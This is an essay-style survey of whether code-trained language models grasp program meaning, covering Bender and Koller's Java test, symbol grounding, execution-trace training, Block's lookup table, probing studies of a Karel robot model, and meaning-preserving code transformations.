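Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, questions whether the octopus has to fail. Early astronomers tried to predict movements they could not explain, and preferring simpler theories can help identify the better one. The octopus might likewise settle on the simplest account of a world that would produce the messages, although Guerzhoy notes that, unlike the astronomers, it has no influence over what it observes, which could affect how fast it learns. If it can feel the tides,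 it might work out which words refer to them. Guerzhoy admits that shared tides could count as cheating, and asks whether messages about physical constants might help in the same way. He shows that nobody has given a clear reason why the octopus couldn't succeed, but he doesn't show that it would.

The underlying worry is older than language models, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named it the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Symbols are grounded when their connection to what they stand for does not run only through other symbols. In Harnad's example, as Bender and Koller retell it, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, however big the dictionary is. In the robot reply to Searle, cameras and limbs would provide the grounding. For program code, running it might do so with much less effort.

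### All the Java on GitHub

Programming languages are designed to be unambiguous, so for Java, Bender and Koller largely set aside the difference between what an expression conventionally means and what its author meant by it. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from inputs to outputs that it computes when compiled and run. The relation a model has to learn, which they call J, pairs each program's text with that function.

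Bender and Koller then imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers publish their work. The model can be of any kind, and training can last any length of time. The data contain only source code, with no bytecode (the lower-level instructions into which a compiler translates Java), no compiler, and no sample inputs and outputs for any specific program. After training, the model receives a program and has to give the correct output.

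The training data for such a model would contain many uses of `Math.max`, and the model could learn where programmers put it and what they usually write between the brackets. It might complete the librarian's fee line correctly. But on this argument, it could not learn from the data that `Math.max(0, -1)` returns 0, because the form of the code doesn't show whether `max` picks the larger or the smaller number.

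Bender and Koller call their own test ridiculous and unfair to draw attention to the reason it is unfair, which is that the training data lacks the information needed to pass. They make the same point with a model trained on large amounts of English text and many photographs, with no connection between the two. Nobody would expect it to answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping, and adding more text or photographs would not supply the connection.

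The information may not be missing from GitHub, because programmers publish unit tests there, which are short pieces of code that check other code. A line such as `assert fee(5) == 0.40` states an input and the output that should result. After colleagues pointed this out, Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests. But they replied that the developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests, and that the learner would then have partial grounding in addition to form.

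The concession seems more important than the reply. Excluding a separate supply of inputs and outputs still leaves the ones that programmers write into their files. A unit test is just more text for a model to predict, and working out the fee would help it predict the `0.40` that follows `fee(5) ==`, even without an explanation of what a test is. Comments can also contain outputs, as when a programmer notes that a book five days late costs 0.40.

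### What a learner can get from equalities

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what a learner could work out from such clues if it had as many as it wanted. They replaced the code with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the text around them. This gives the learner more than GitHub would, where it has only the assertions that people happened to write.

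They also defined a standard of success, which they call emulation. An emulator reads an expression, queries the oracle a finite number of times, and produces a representation of the expression, such as a number. A second program, which cannot query the oracle, then receives two representations and a context. It must always determine correctly whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. This standard is functional and leaves open whether the symbols mean anything to the emulator.

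Consider a language with only three expressions, `2`, `3` and `5 - 3`. Each has the same value wherever it occurs, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. The emulator goes through the expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the position of the first expression that equals it:

1. `2` equals itself, so its representation is 1.
2. `3` does not equal `2`, but it equals itself, so its representation is 2.
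3. `5 - 3` equals `2`, so its representation is 1.

The second program compares these numbers and finds that `5 - 3` and `2` have the same value and that `3` has a different one. The method works for every strongly transparent language, even one with infinitely many expressions, because the search always ends, at the latest when it reaches the expression itself in the list. The emulator groups equal expressions together without using the fact that `2` can count things.

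Now add a fourth expression, `days - 3`, whose value depends on an earlier line:

| Expression | Value after `days = 5` | Value after `days = 6` |
|---|---|---|
| `2` | 2 | 2 |
| `3` | 3 | 3 |
| `5 - 3` | 2 | 2 |
| `days - 3` | 2 | 3 |

`days - 3` can't have a single position in the list, because it equals `2` in one context and `3` in the other. With only two contexts, the emulator can query both and store both answers. The difficulty arises when there are infinitely many contexts and the answers depend on something the learner cannot observe.

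Merrill and colleagues prove this with a comparison to a hidden number, and their proof is easy to adapt to the library. Suppose a book counts as lost once it is M days late, and the program checks `days < M`. The value of M appears nowhere in the code, and it may be infinite, since some libraries never declare a book lost. The learner can choose any number for `days` and ask whether `days < M` has the same value as `True`.

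If the library has no limit, every answer is yes. The emulator must eventually stop making queries. If the largest number it tried was 1,000, a library with a limit of 1,001 days would have given the same answers, so the emulator would produce the same representations for both libraries. But when `days` is 1,001, the check is true for the unlimited library and false for the limited one. The second program receives the same information in both cases and gives the same verdict, which must be wrong for one of them. An emulator could try larger numbers, but some library would always have a limit just beyond them. So no algorithm can emulate every language in this family, meaning the task is uncomputable.

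Each language in the family is easy by itself, since anyone who knows M can run every program in it. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. The problem disappears if `days` has a maximum value, because the learner can then find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for values up to a million.

Their standard also allows no errors. A learner with Guerzhoy's preference for simple theories might guess that there is no limit and be right about most libraries. The theorem shows that no strategy is right about all of them. This supports Bender and Koller's claim that assertions need not be enough, but it gives little reason to expect a model to get ordinary Java wrong, because the rules of Java contain no secret number.

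### Predicting what a program returns

Early experiments supported Bender and Koller's view. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues asked a Google model with 137 billion parameters what short Python programs would return. The model had learned from web pages, including tutorials and question-and-answer sites, so it had seen more than the Java test allows. Even so, given only the code, it predicted the output for one input correctly just 16.4% of the time, and it got two inputs right for only 8.6% of the programs.

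The model did better, scoring 27.2%, when it saw two examples of inputs and outputs but no code. Adding the code to those examples raised the score only to 28.8%. This is strange if the model was following the program, because only the code determines the answer. Extra training on execution tasks raised the code-only score to 20.8%. Yet the largest models could write programs for 59.6% of the problems in the same collection, counting a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed its tests. They could often write code whose output they could not predict, much as the octopus could discuss catapults.

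That gap has since narrowed a great deal. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for evaluating code models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted the output of the Java test programs with perfect accuracy. Older and smaller models in the comparison often scored below 50% on the code-reasoning tasks.

In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, with 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. They switched off all tools, so the models could not run any code. For each case, the models had to predict the final output for two inputs, one that led to a shorter run and one that led to a longer run, as well as the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. In one case, the loop ran five times in the shorter run and 1,002 times in the longer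 one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best scores, but they depended heavily on its reasoning setting, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering. The figures are percentages of the answers it completed:

| Task | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables partway through the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
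| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

The researchers chose the inputs and stopping points themselves, so a model that only recalled familiar programs would have trouble with these questions. The high-reasoning scores are therefore good evidence of some functional understanding of behaviour, but they are uneven. Across 2,397 comparisons using the same Python code, the longer input turned 528 right answers wrong and only 147 wrong answers right. Chen and colleagues caution that a longer run can also involve different branches and larger values, so length may not be the cause. On one complicated routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, the best setting answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the others answered none.

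A person working through a thousand loop steps by hand would also make mistakes, and nobody would conclude that she didn't know what a loop was. We also can't determine from the scores whether a model keeps track of the variables internally. That requires examining its internal activity.

### Training on records of execution

None of these experiments was the Java test as Bender and Koller set it. They defined a "language model" as a system trained only to predict strings, and they said their argument does not cover systems whose training data go beyond form. Many developers now train coding models on the results of running code, so the premise no longer describes those models. A high score for one of them does not refute the argument, but it makes the argument less relevant to the tools programmers use.

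The clearest example is Code World Model, which Meta released in September 2025. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) argue that a coding model should learn what code does when it runs as well as what it looks like. They ran large numbers of Python programs and recorded the local variables before and after each line. For the fee line, the record would show that `days` was 5 before it ran and `fee` was 0.40 after. The model learned to predict these records, called execution traces, from the code. The team collected traces for more than 120 million functions, and three million records of agents working on software in environments where they could run commands. They say this training should ground the model's predictions in the systems that produce the data.

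To measure the effect of the traces, the team trained smaller models with and without them. Learning from the traces what each line does raised the models' accuracy at predicting the outputs of short Python functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. But it barely changed the share of problems they solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in published software, which went from 18.6% to 18.4%. That share rose to 22.1% when the team added the records of agents at work.

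*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where Meta's model goes wrong. The model correctly predicted 85.0% of outputs on a standard set of short functions. Strings of characters made up only 46% of the outputs but accounted for 73% of the wrong predictions. When Rahmani nested simple operations five deep, the model made no mistakes with numbers, lists and other non-string data, but it was right only 25% of the time with strings. This difference is odd given the argument about form and meaning. Rahmani blames the way models divide text into pieces. The characters `-.` may form one piece when they stand alone but belong to different pieces inside a longer string, so the model fails to find them there.

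Rahmani also gave the model long sequences of commands that shuffled the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, usually because it wrote down the wrong next command and continued from it. When he supplied the correct command at every step, it still had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps. So it had learned fairly well what a command does to the variables, and its errors came mainly from losing track of which command came next.

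### What execution can ground

One answer to the Java test is that running code grounds its meaning. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as a function from inputs to outputs, and execution traces record a machine computing such functions. If the model predicts 0.60 and the machine returned 0.40, the machine's result makes the prediction wrong, regardless of what programmers tend to write. Bender and Koller accept that a learner can get meaning from such data, to the extent that the data represent it.

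The opposing answer is that traces only add more symbols, because the model receives them as text, like everything else. On this view, adding traces is like giving Harnad's student of Chinese a second dictionary written only in Chinese, and Searle's operator could process a million traces without learning that a program had run.

A learner that has only symbols has access to the word "coconut" but not to the coconut it stands for. It can have access to a program's output, because an output such as the fee line's 0.40 is itself text. The first answer therefore seems right about behaviour in the programmer's sense, and the improvement in output prediction is consistent with it. The second may still be right about understanding in Searle's sense, and it is certainly right that a trace does not show what the 0.40 is a payment for.

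Neither answer connects the code to the library. At one library the 3 stands for closed days and at the other it is a grace period, but the two programs produce identical traces for the same inputs. Meta's team left global variables and effects outside the program out of its traces, but including them would not help here, because the program does not cause the library to close. Equality assertions can't distinguish the two lines either. The lines have the same value in every context, so an emulator that met the standard of Merrill and colleagues could correctly give them the same representation. Yet if both libraries open for an extra day, only the line where the 3 stands for closed days should change.

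Unit tests reveal a little more about intent, since somebody has to choose the expected values. If the librarians wrote `assert fee(14) == 1.60`, we would learn that they wanted all six closed days subtracted, which no run of the existing line could show. We would not learn why they wanted that. The reason belongs to M, the relation between expressions and intents, which Bender and Koller mostly put aside when they moved from English to Java. A coding agent has to get it from the librarian's messages, from comments, or from what people have written about libraries in general. Like the octopus, the agent is reading about a place it has never visited, but it can ask the librarian why she chose 3.

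## A model trained on robot programs, examined from inside

A model that gives 1.20 for a book nine days late may have calculated the fee from the fee line, or it may be repeating an answer from its training data. Researchers can sometimes find out which by examining the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each piece of text.

### Block's table of conversations

Ned Block, one of Searle's critics, gave the classic reason for looking inside. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine then works as follows:

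1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C.

This machine would have a sensible reply to everything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

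Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He doesn't require the cause to resemble a human brain, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians because their minds worked differently. He rules out only the table and admits he can't say much about what it lacks.

The difference also matters when the code has to change. A table of late fees for 0 to 365 days has 366 rows and gives the same fees as the fee line over that range. When the library opens for an extra day, a programmer has to change one number in the line but 363 rows of the table.

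### Could the rule book be a table?

Searle said little about how his rule book was organised, but Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that it could not have been a table like Block's. People outside the room can ask in Chinese for the product of any two whole numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, and a book with finitely many pages has room for only finitely many entries. So the arithmetic part of the book must contain a method that works for numbers it doesn't list.

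This follows if the room has to answer every such question, but no real test requires that. A judge can type only so many digits in an hour, and a Chinese speaker who refused to multiply two 1,000-digit numbers would still seem human. Block noted that programmers could build his machine for a test of any fixed length. A method also has practical limits, since the operator would eventually run out of scratch paper.

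Choi accepts that Block's challenge appears to survive when conversations have a maximum length, but he objects to the size of the table it would require. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings of 100 words. Storing a 100-word reply to each, at about 1,300 bits per reply, would take roughly 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block had considered an even larger number, 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's test, and answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

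Block's argument shows that sensible replies are not the same thing as intelligence, but sensible replies over a wide enough range are still excellent evidence against a plain table, as Choi's argument shows. Fagan (2026), in the short research note *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, also grants that a table could match a compact set of rules at any finite length, though it would need an enormous amount of storage.

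Ruling out a lookup table doesn't establish understanding. Even a pocket calculator multiplies numbers that nobody listed for it. Choi would say that a system with a general method for multiplying "knows" multiplication, but he reserves "understanding" for constructing and modifying such methods. He also claims to refute Searle's premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics, at least where we can specify the correct answers. But Searle's argument already grants that the system gives correct answers, so Choi's refutation works only if semantics consists of nothing more than giving them.

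Language models are far too small to be Block's table, though they can store a great deal. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that models memorise some training passages word for word and exploit shallow patterns in word sequences. They also describe more sophisticated mechanisms in the same models, and conclude that one should ask which mechanism produces a given answer.

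### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied this question in a model that writes very simple programs. They used Karel, a 1970s teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. They left out loops and conditions, so a program is just a list of commands, drawn from a set of five. `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` turn it on the spot, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square.

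The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each one on five random grids. For each program, they combined the five starting grids, the five finishing grids and the program into a single text, which never gave the robot's position partway through a run. They then trained a new model with 350 million parameters on these texts, and its only task was to predict the next piece of text.

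The grids make this model's task easier than Bender and Koller's Java test, because they supply inputs and outputs. They resemble the unit tests that Bender and Koller conceded might be enough, although nobody equipped this model to interpret them.

After training, the model had to write programs that turned a given starting grid into a given finishing grid. It succeeded on 92.4% of 10,000 tests. The test grids were new, so it could not have done this by looking up whole examples. The training texts also covered only a small share of the possible programs. Five commands allow about 12 million programs of six to ten commands, and the texts included at most about 4% of them.

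The model improved unevenly. For the first half of training, it wrote repetitive programs and got about 10% of the tests right. At one point it answered everything with nine `pickMarker` commands. In the third quarter, its programs became much more varied, but its accuracy rose only to 25%. Almost all the remaining improvement came in the last quarter. Jin and Rinard call the third quarter "syntax acquisition" and the last "semantics acquisition", because the programs first came to look like the training programs and only later began to do what the grids required.

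### Reading the robot's position

Jin and Rinard used probes to find out whether the model kept track of the robot. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. At regular intervals during the model's training, they had it write programs and saved its activity before each command, averaged into 1,024 numbers. They also ran the unfinished programs to find out where the robot was.

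The probes had to work out three things from the 1,024 numbers: which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting square and in which direction, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Jin and Rinard tried a linear probe, which can only weigh the numbers and add them up, and two more powerful ones, which were small neural networks. They combined the accuracies for the three facts into one score, using the geometric mean. These are the scores at the end of training, in per cent:

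| Probe | After the command the model is about to write | One command later | Two commands later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| True current state, assumed not to change | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

The last row is a baseline for the predictions about later commands, which assumes that the robot's true current state will not change. Only the two-layer probe beats it, and only two commands ahead, by 1.7 points. But the probes start from an imperfect reading of the current state, and their accuracy falls much less as the predictions go further ahead. This suggests that the model's activity carries some information about commands it has not yet written.

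Jin and Rinard describe this as information about what the model "intends" to say. That is a strong word, because the model's input includes the finishing grids, which could supply some of the information. When Jin and Rinard blanked out those grids and fed the model random programs, the two-layer probe's score for the state two commands ahead fell to 53.9%. This fall is hard to interpret, because nothing can reliably predict the next commands in a random program. The same probe still scored 82.5% for the state after the last command the model had received. So even without the finishing grids, the model's activity contained a good deal of information about what the robot had done so far.

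During the second half of training, the probes' scores rose along with the share of correct programs. A linear fit between the two explains 82% to 90% of the variation, depending on the probe. This is consistent with the model using the robot's position to write its programs, but many things improve together during training without necessarily causing one another.

### Did the probes do the work?

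Because Jin and Rinard trained the probes on the right answers, a probe could learn what the commands do and work out the robot's position by itself, even if the model's activity contained only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. The semantics would then be in the probe, and the model would have only a record of symbols.

To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the saved activity but changed what the commands meant. In one version they swapped left and right. In the other they reassigned all five commands, so that `move` turned the robot left and `turnRight` moved it forward. Here is how a short program runs under each set of meanings if the robot starts facing north and meets no obstacles:

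| Command | Ordinary meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | 1 north, facing north | 1 north, facing north | at start, facing west |
| `turnRight` | 1 north, facing east | 1 north, facing west | 1 west, facing west |
| `move` | 1 north and 1 east, facing east | 1 north and 1 west, facing west | 1 west, facing south |

They then trained new probes to read these altered states from the old activity. If the activity were only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the ordinary ones. If it already encoded the robot's real state, the altered states should be harder to read. These are the scores for the state after the next command, in per cent:

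| Probe | Ordinary meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the ordinary meanings. This counts against the idea that the activity is *only* a neutral list of commands, the hypothesis Jin and Rinard set out to reject. But it doesn't show that the 82.3% figure measures what the model represents, because a two-layer probe could recover the swapped state almost as well, even though the model was never trained on a language in which `turnRight` means left. The probe may have read the robot's real state and mirrored it, or it may have worked through a list of commands, and the control can't distinguish between these.

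Reassigning all five commands produced a bigger gap, but the comparison is less even. In the ordinary language, `putMarker` and `pickMarker` don't affect any of the three facts the probes were trained to predict. In the reassigned version, those commands turn the robot, so its state may be harder to follow. When Jin and Rinard blanked out the finishing grids, the gap for swapped directions never exceeded 0.7 points, while the gap for the reassigned commands mostly remained. The control shows that the model's activity matches the real meanings better than the altered ones, but how much better is uncertain.

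Jin and Rinard also checked whether the model was only recalling states from its training data. The shortest training program had six commands, so none of the finishing grids in the training data came from a program of one to five commands. Yet the two-layer probe identified the robot's position 93.3% of the time after one command and 74.9% of the time after five. This test doesn't fully rule out recall, because `pickMarker` does nothing on a square without markers, so a six-command program can have the same effect as a much shorter one. The simpler probes also identified the robot's direction better at six commands than at five, which Jin and Rinard take as a sign of some recall. They conclude that the model uses both recall and inference.

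### From information to use

Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the model. A thermometer on a kitchen wall carries information about the oven, but the oven doesn't use it. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens.

Suppose the robot faces north and has to finish one square to the east. The model writes `turnRight` and is about to write `move`. An experimenter edits the model's activity so that a probe reads "north" instead of "east". If the model relies on that information to choose commands, it should write `turnRight` a second time. A random edit of the same size should not have this effect, though it might spoil the program in another way.

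Jin and Rinard's control changed what the probes had to read, not the model's activity. They do cite an experiment that changed a model's activity, by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on transcripts of Othello games. Li and colleagues used probes to edit the board position inside the model, and its next moves were consistent with the edited board. That is better evidence that a model uses the information probes find in it than anything in the robot study, although it concerns a game and not a programming language.

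Researchers have also intervened on a much larger model, Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a "feature", a direction in the space of the model's internal activity, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, its reply was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." So the feature affects what the model writes. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so this result reveals less about what the feature normally does than a small edit with a predictable result would.

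Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in that model, including some for properties of code. Beckmann and Queloz also report a 2025 finding by Tarng and colleagues that relates more closely to what code does. A feature for eyes responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to lines of code that draw eyes when run. This is evidence that the model contains information connecting the code to what it draws, but by itself it doesn't show that the model uses that information to write or correct drawings.

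### What would make it a representation?

A state inside the model could carry information about the robot and affect the next command without representing the robot to the model. Beckmann and Queloz discuss what else a representation might need. On one account, which they take from recent work by Yetman and by Williams, a state represents something if it helps cause the model's behaviour towards that thing and its use explains why the model succeeds. Editing experiments can test the first condition. To test the second, researchers would have to show that the robot model writes correct programs *because* the state matches where the robot is.

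Many philosophers add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a state that usually occurs when the robot faces east occurs when it faces north. That is an error if the state has the *function* of indicating east, and otherwise just an exception. Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière (2025), who argue that training gives a model's states such functions because it keeps the ones that help the model predict correctly. This resembles Dretske's view that real content comes from a history of learning. But training rewarded the robot model for predicting text, and nobody checked whether it tracked the robot correctly partway through a program. On this account, oddly, the state could have the function of indicating east only because indicating east helped the model predict text.

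Beckmann and Queloz go on to distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which builds on the one before:

- *Conceptual understanding* means having a feature that connects the different appearances of one thing, as the bridge feature does.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting such features into facts and keeping track of how the facts change.
- *Principled understanding* means having a compact mechanism that replaces many memorised facts with the rule behind them.

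On this scheme, the robot model probably has something of the second kind, because its activity changes with the robot's position. The third kind would require a mechanism that, for example, turns north into east and east into south by the same rule. Jin and Rinard did not look for one. Other researchers have seen models acquire such mechanisms during training, a process called "grokking". For a long time the model appears only to memorise its examples. Then it fairly suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly, usually while its internal workings become simpler, as if a rule had replaced the stored answers.

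The scheme is useful because it allows for a model that understands one thing by rule and another by rote. It describes degrees of functional understanding, though Beckmann and Queloz believe such findings can justify speaking of understanding in a non-metaphorical sense. None of the scheme's three kinds of understanding includes purpose, and the robot study could not have tested for it because the programs were random, with no purpose behind the robot's movements.

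### More symbols on the scratch paper

Searle would probably have been unimpressed by all this, because on his view any structure found inside a program is just more syntax. His operator could run the robot model by hand and write the 1,024 numbers on scratch paper. A researcher could use a probe to read from those numbers that the robot faces east, but the operator would still see only numbers and wouldn't know there was a robot. For Searle, "east" is the researcher's interpretation of the numbers, just as 0.40 is the librarian's interpretation of what her computer prints.

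Functionalists, who hold that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role, would reply that it doesn't matter whether the operator understands. The state changes when the robot turns. If the editing experiment succeeded, it would show that the state also guides the next command and causes errors when it is wrong. A functionalist would say that a state with enough of these connections is about the robot's direction, no matter who is reading the scratch paper. A single state in a small model may have too few of these connections, but then the model would need only more of the same kind of organisation.

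Block's views only partly support either side. He agreed with the functionalists that internal processing matters, and a model that tracked the robot by rule would differ from his lookup table in the way he thought important. But he doubted that the right organisation is enough for a mind. He imagined a body operated by a crowd of tiny people who copy the causal structure of someone's mental states, and he took seriously the view that the body would have no mind of its own.

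The editing experiment could therefore determine whether the robot model uses the robot's direction, but it couldn't settle this dispute, because Searle, Block and the functionalists could all predict the second `turnRight`.

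## Code that looks different and does the same

Most people who use a coding model can't examine its internal activity, but they can change the code they give it and see whether its answers change. If a programmer renames the variables in the fee line or puts its parts in a different order, the library still charges the same fees. This is called a meaning-preserving change, because it alters how the code looks but not what it computes. Someone who follows what the line does should give the same answers as before, while an imitator who relies on how the code looks may get some wrong.

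Here are some versions of the fee line, with the fees they charge for books five days and two days late:

| Change | Code | Five days | Two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `fee = max(0, days - 3) * 0.20` | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Neutral names | `x = max(0, y - 3) * 0.20` | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Misleading names | `refund = max(0, pages - 3) * 0.20` | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Parts reordered | `fee = 0.20 * max(days - 3, 0)` | 0.40 | 0.00 |
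| 0 and 3 exchanged | `fee = max(3, days - 0) * 0.20` | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The last row tests whether the model notices when a change does alter the fee. It contains exactly the same characters as the first row, in a different order. Steady answers prove little by themselves, because a model that answered "0.40" to everything would also give the same answer after a name changed.

The test is about what the code does, not what it is for. The names `fee` and `days` are the only hints in the line that it concerns lateness, so a model asked about the line's purpose can reasonably give a different answer once they are gone. The names shouldn't affect its answer if it is asked what the line returns for 5.

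### Early experiments

Python lets programmers rename even its built-in functions. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone and colleagues used this to test language models. They began a program with a line that swapped two names, such as `len`, which normally measures the length of something, and `print`, which normally displays it. The code after that line had to use each name with its new meaning. The models tended to use the usual meanings instead, and some larger models were more confident in the wrong continuation than smaller ones. A programmer would find such a program odd but could continue it correctly by following the first line.

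*An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models in Understanding Code Semantics* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models keep their answers when code is rewritten without changing its meaning, and change them when the meaning changes. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, summarised code, named it and predicted its output. Each model worked on code it had written itself, so that unfamiliar code would not count against it. The models were better at keeping their answers steady than at changing them when the meaning changed.

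One of their examples is a method called `belowZero`, which adds up a list of transactions and returns "true" if the balance ever becomes negative. Microsoft's small model phi-2 summarised it correctly. The researchers then removed the check on the balance, so that the method returned "true" for any list with at least one entry. In this case the model behaved much like a competent imitator, still writing that the method returned "true" if the sum was below zero. A tool that estimates how much each part of the input affected the output pointed to the method's name, among other words.

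An earlier experiment gave a more favourable result. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (Ahmed, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied two small models trained mainly to fill in blanks in code. Suppose a program does one thing if `a == b` (a equals b) and another otherwise. If someone swaps the two outcomes, the condition must become `a != b` (a does not equal b) for the program to behave as before. The researchers made such swaps in Java code kept out of the training data, blanked out the comparison sign, and asked the models to restore it.

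The better model restored 88.0% of the signs in the original programs and 68.3% in the altered ones. It got both versions of the same program right 65.2% of the time. A model that always chose the most common sign would never have got both right, and a similar model trained on ordinary prose got both right 1.9% of the time. Replacing the programmers' variable names with unhelpful ones lowered the better model's rate of getting both right only slightly, to 64.6%.

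This is hard to explain if the models had learned only which signs are common, but they could still have used fairly shallow patterns. For example, programs often check whether a value is missing and, if it is, create a new one. A model could learn from this that `==` usually comes before code that creates something, which is more than counting signs but doesn't require working out what the program does.

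Other researchers have asked models directly whether two programs are equivalent. In *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025) wrote 11 small Python programs, from well-known sorting methods to less familiar algorithms, and changed them in ways that a compiler can undo when it simplifies code. In the fee line, such a change would be copying `days` into a second variable and using the copy, or writing the 3 as `2 * 2 - 1`.

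The seven models misjudged the altered programs in about 41% of cases. When the prompt mentioned the possible kinds of alteration, the error rate fell to about 29%. Anthropic's Claude did best, with an average error rate of 19%, and Google's Gemini did worst, at 55%.

When Laneve and colleagues added programs with real differences, the models' error rate fell to 24% without the hint and 18% with it. The researchers suggest that detecting a mistake is easier than proving that code is correct. But a tendency to answer "different" would also lower the error rate with no gain in understanding, because that answer is wrong for every equivalent pair and right for every added one. The models were chatbots from early 2025, and none of them had to run the code.

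### Tasks that grow

Coding agents can run code, and a study by Balepur and colleagues shows how much difference this makes. Their framework, CABRA, generates each program from scratch by drawing a random diagram of functions that call one another and turning it into Python, so the models cannot have seen the answers in training. The model must then make one of five kinds of edit, such as deleting unused functions or passing a new value down through every function that needs it.

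To make the tasks larger, the researchers increased one of four quantities from 5 to as many as 200:

- the number of functions to edit
- the number of functions to leave alone
- the number of steps needed to work out a value
- the number of extra instructions

The test compared each function in the edited program with the correct version on 50 random inputs. The model failed the task if even one result was wrong.

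Models without tools did worse as any of the four grew, while agents did worse only as the number of extra instructions grew. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did no worse even with 200 extra instructions. On the largest tasks of the first three kinds, the small GPT-5.4 Mini did better as an agent than the much stronger GPT-5.5 did without tools.

The agents' records show that they managed this by running code to see what it returned and often by searching for a function's name with `grep`, a standard tool that finds given text in files. To move a variable through many functions, they wrote scripts to edit the code. A script that can edit five functions can usually edit 200, so the larger task doesn't necessarily require more reasoning.

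When an agent works this way, it is unclear who understands the program. `grep` doesn't, because it would match `days` in any text, not only in code. According to the systems reply to Searle, we should judge the agent as a whole, but it still helps to ask what each part had to get right. A model that writes a script to edit 200 functions has to apply a general rule for the change, and we would count that as some evidence of understanding in a human programmer. Here, though, the researchers had explained the rule in the task and given a worked example.

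So the near-perfect scores are good evidence that agents can turn a described procedure into a working script, but weaker evidence that the agents knew what all 200 functions computed, because they often didn't need to know.

### Counting steps of understanding

Balepur and colleagues used a small language model to sort the agents' tool calls by what each call did. Editing made up 36% of the calls, reading 22%, analysing 14% and searching 11%. When a researcher labelled a sample without seeing the model's labels, the labels matched 94% of the time. As the number of functions to edit or search through grew, the agents wrote more text while reading and analysing code, but not while editing it.

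The study counts these reading and analysing steps as "understanding", but a student who reads a page ten times may understand it less well than one who reads it once. The researchers defend the label by noting that 69% of the reading and 56% of the analysing came before an agent's first edit. They also gave agents tasks that needed more editing but little extra thought, such as copying longer comments. The agents wrote more while editing, without a comparable increase in reading or analysis. This shows that the study can distinguish preparation from editing, but not how much the agents learned from their preparation.

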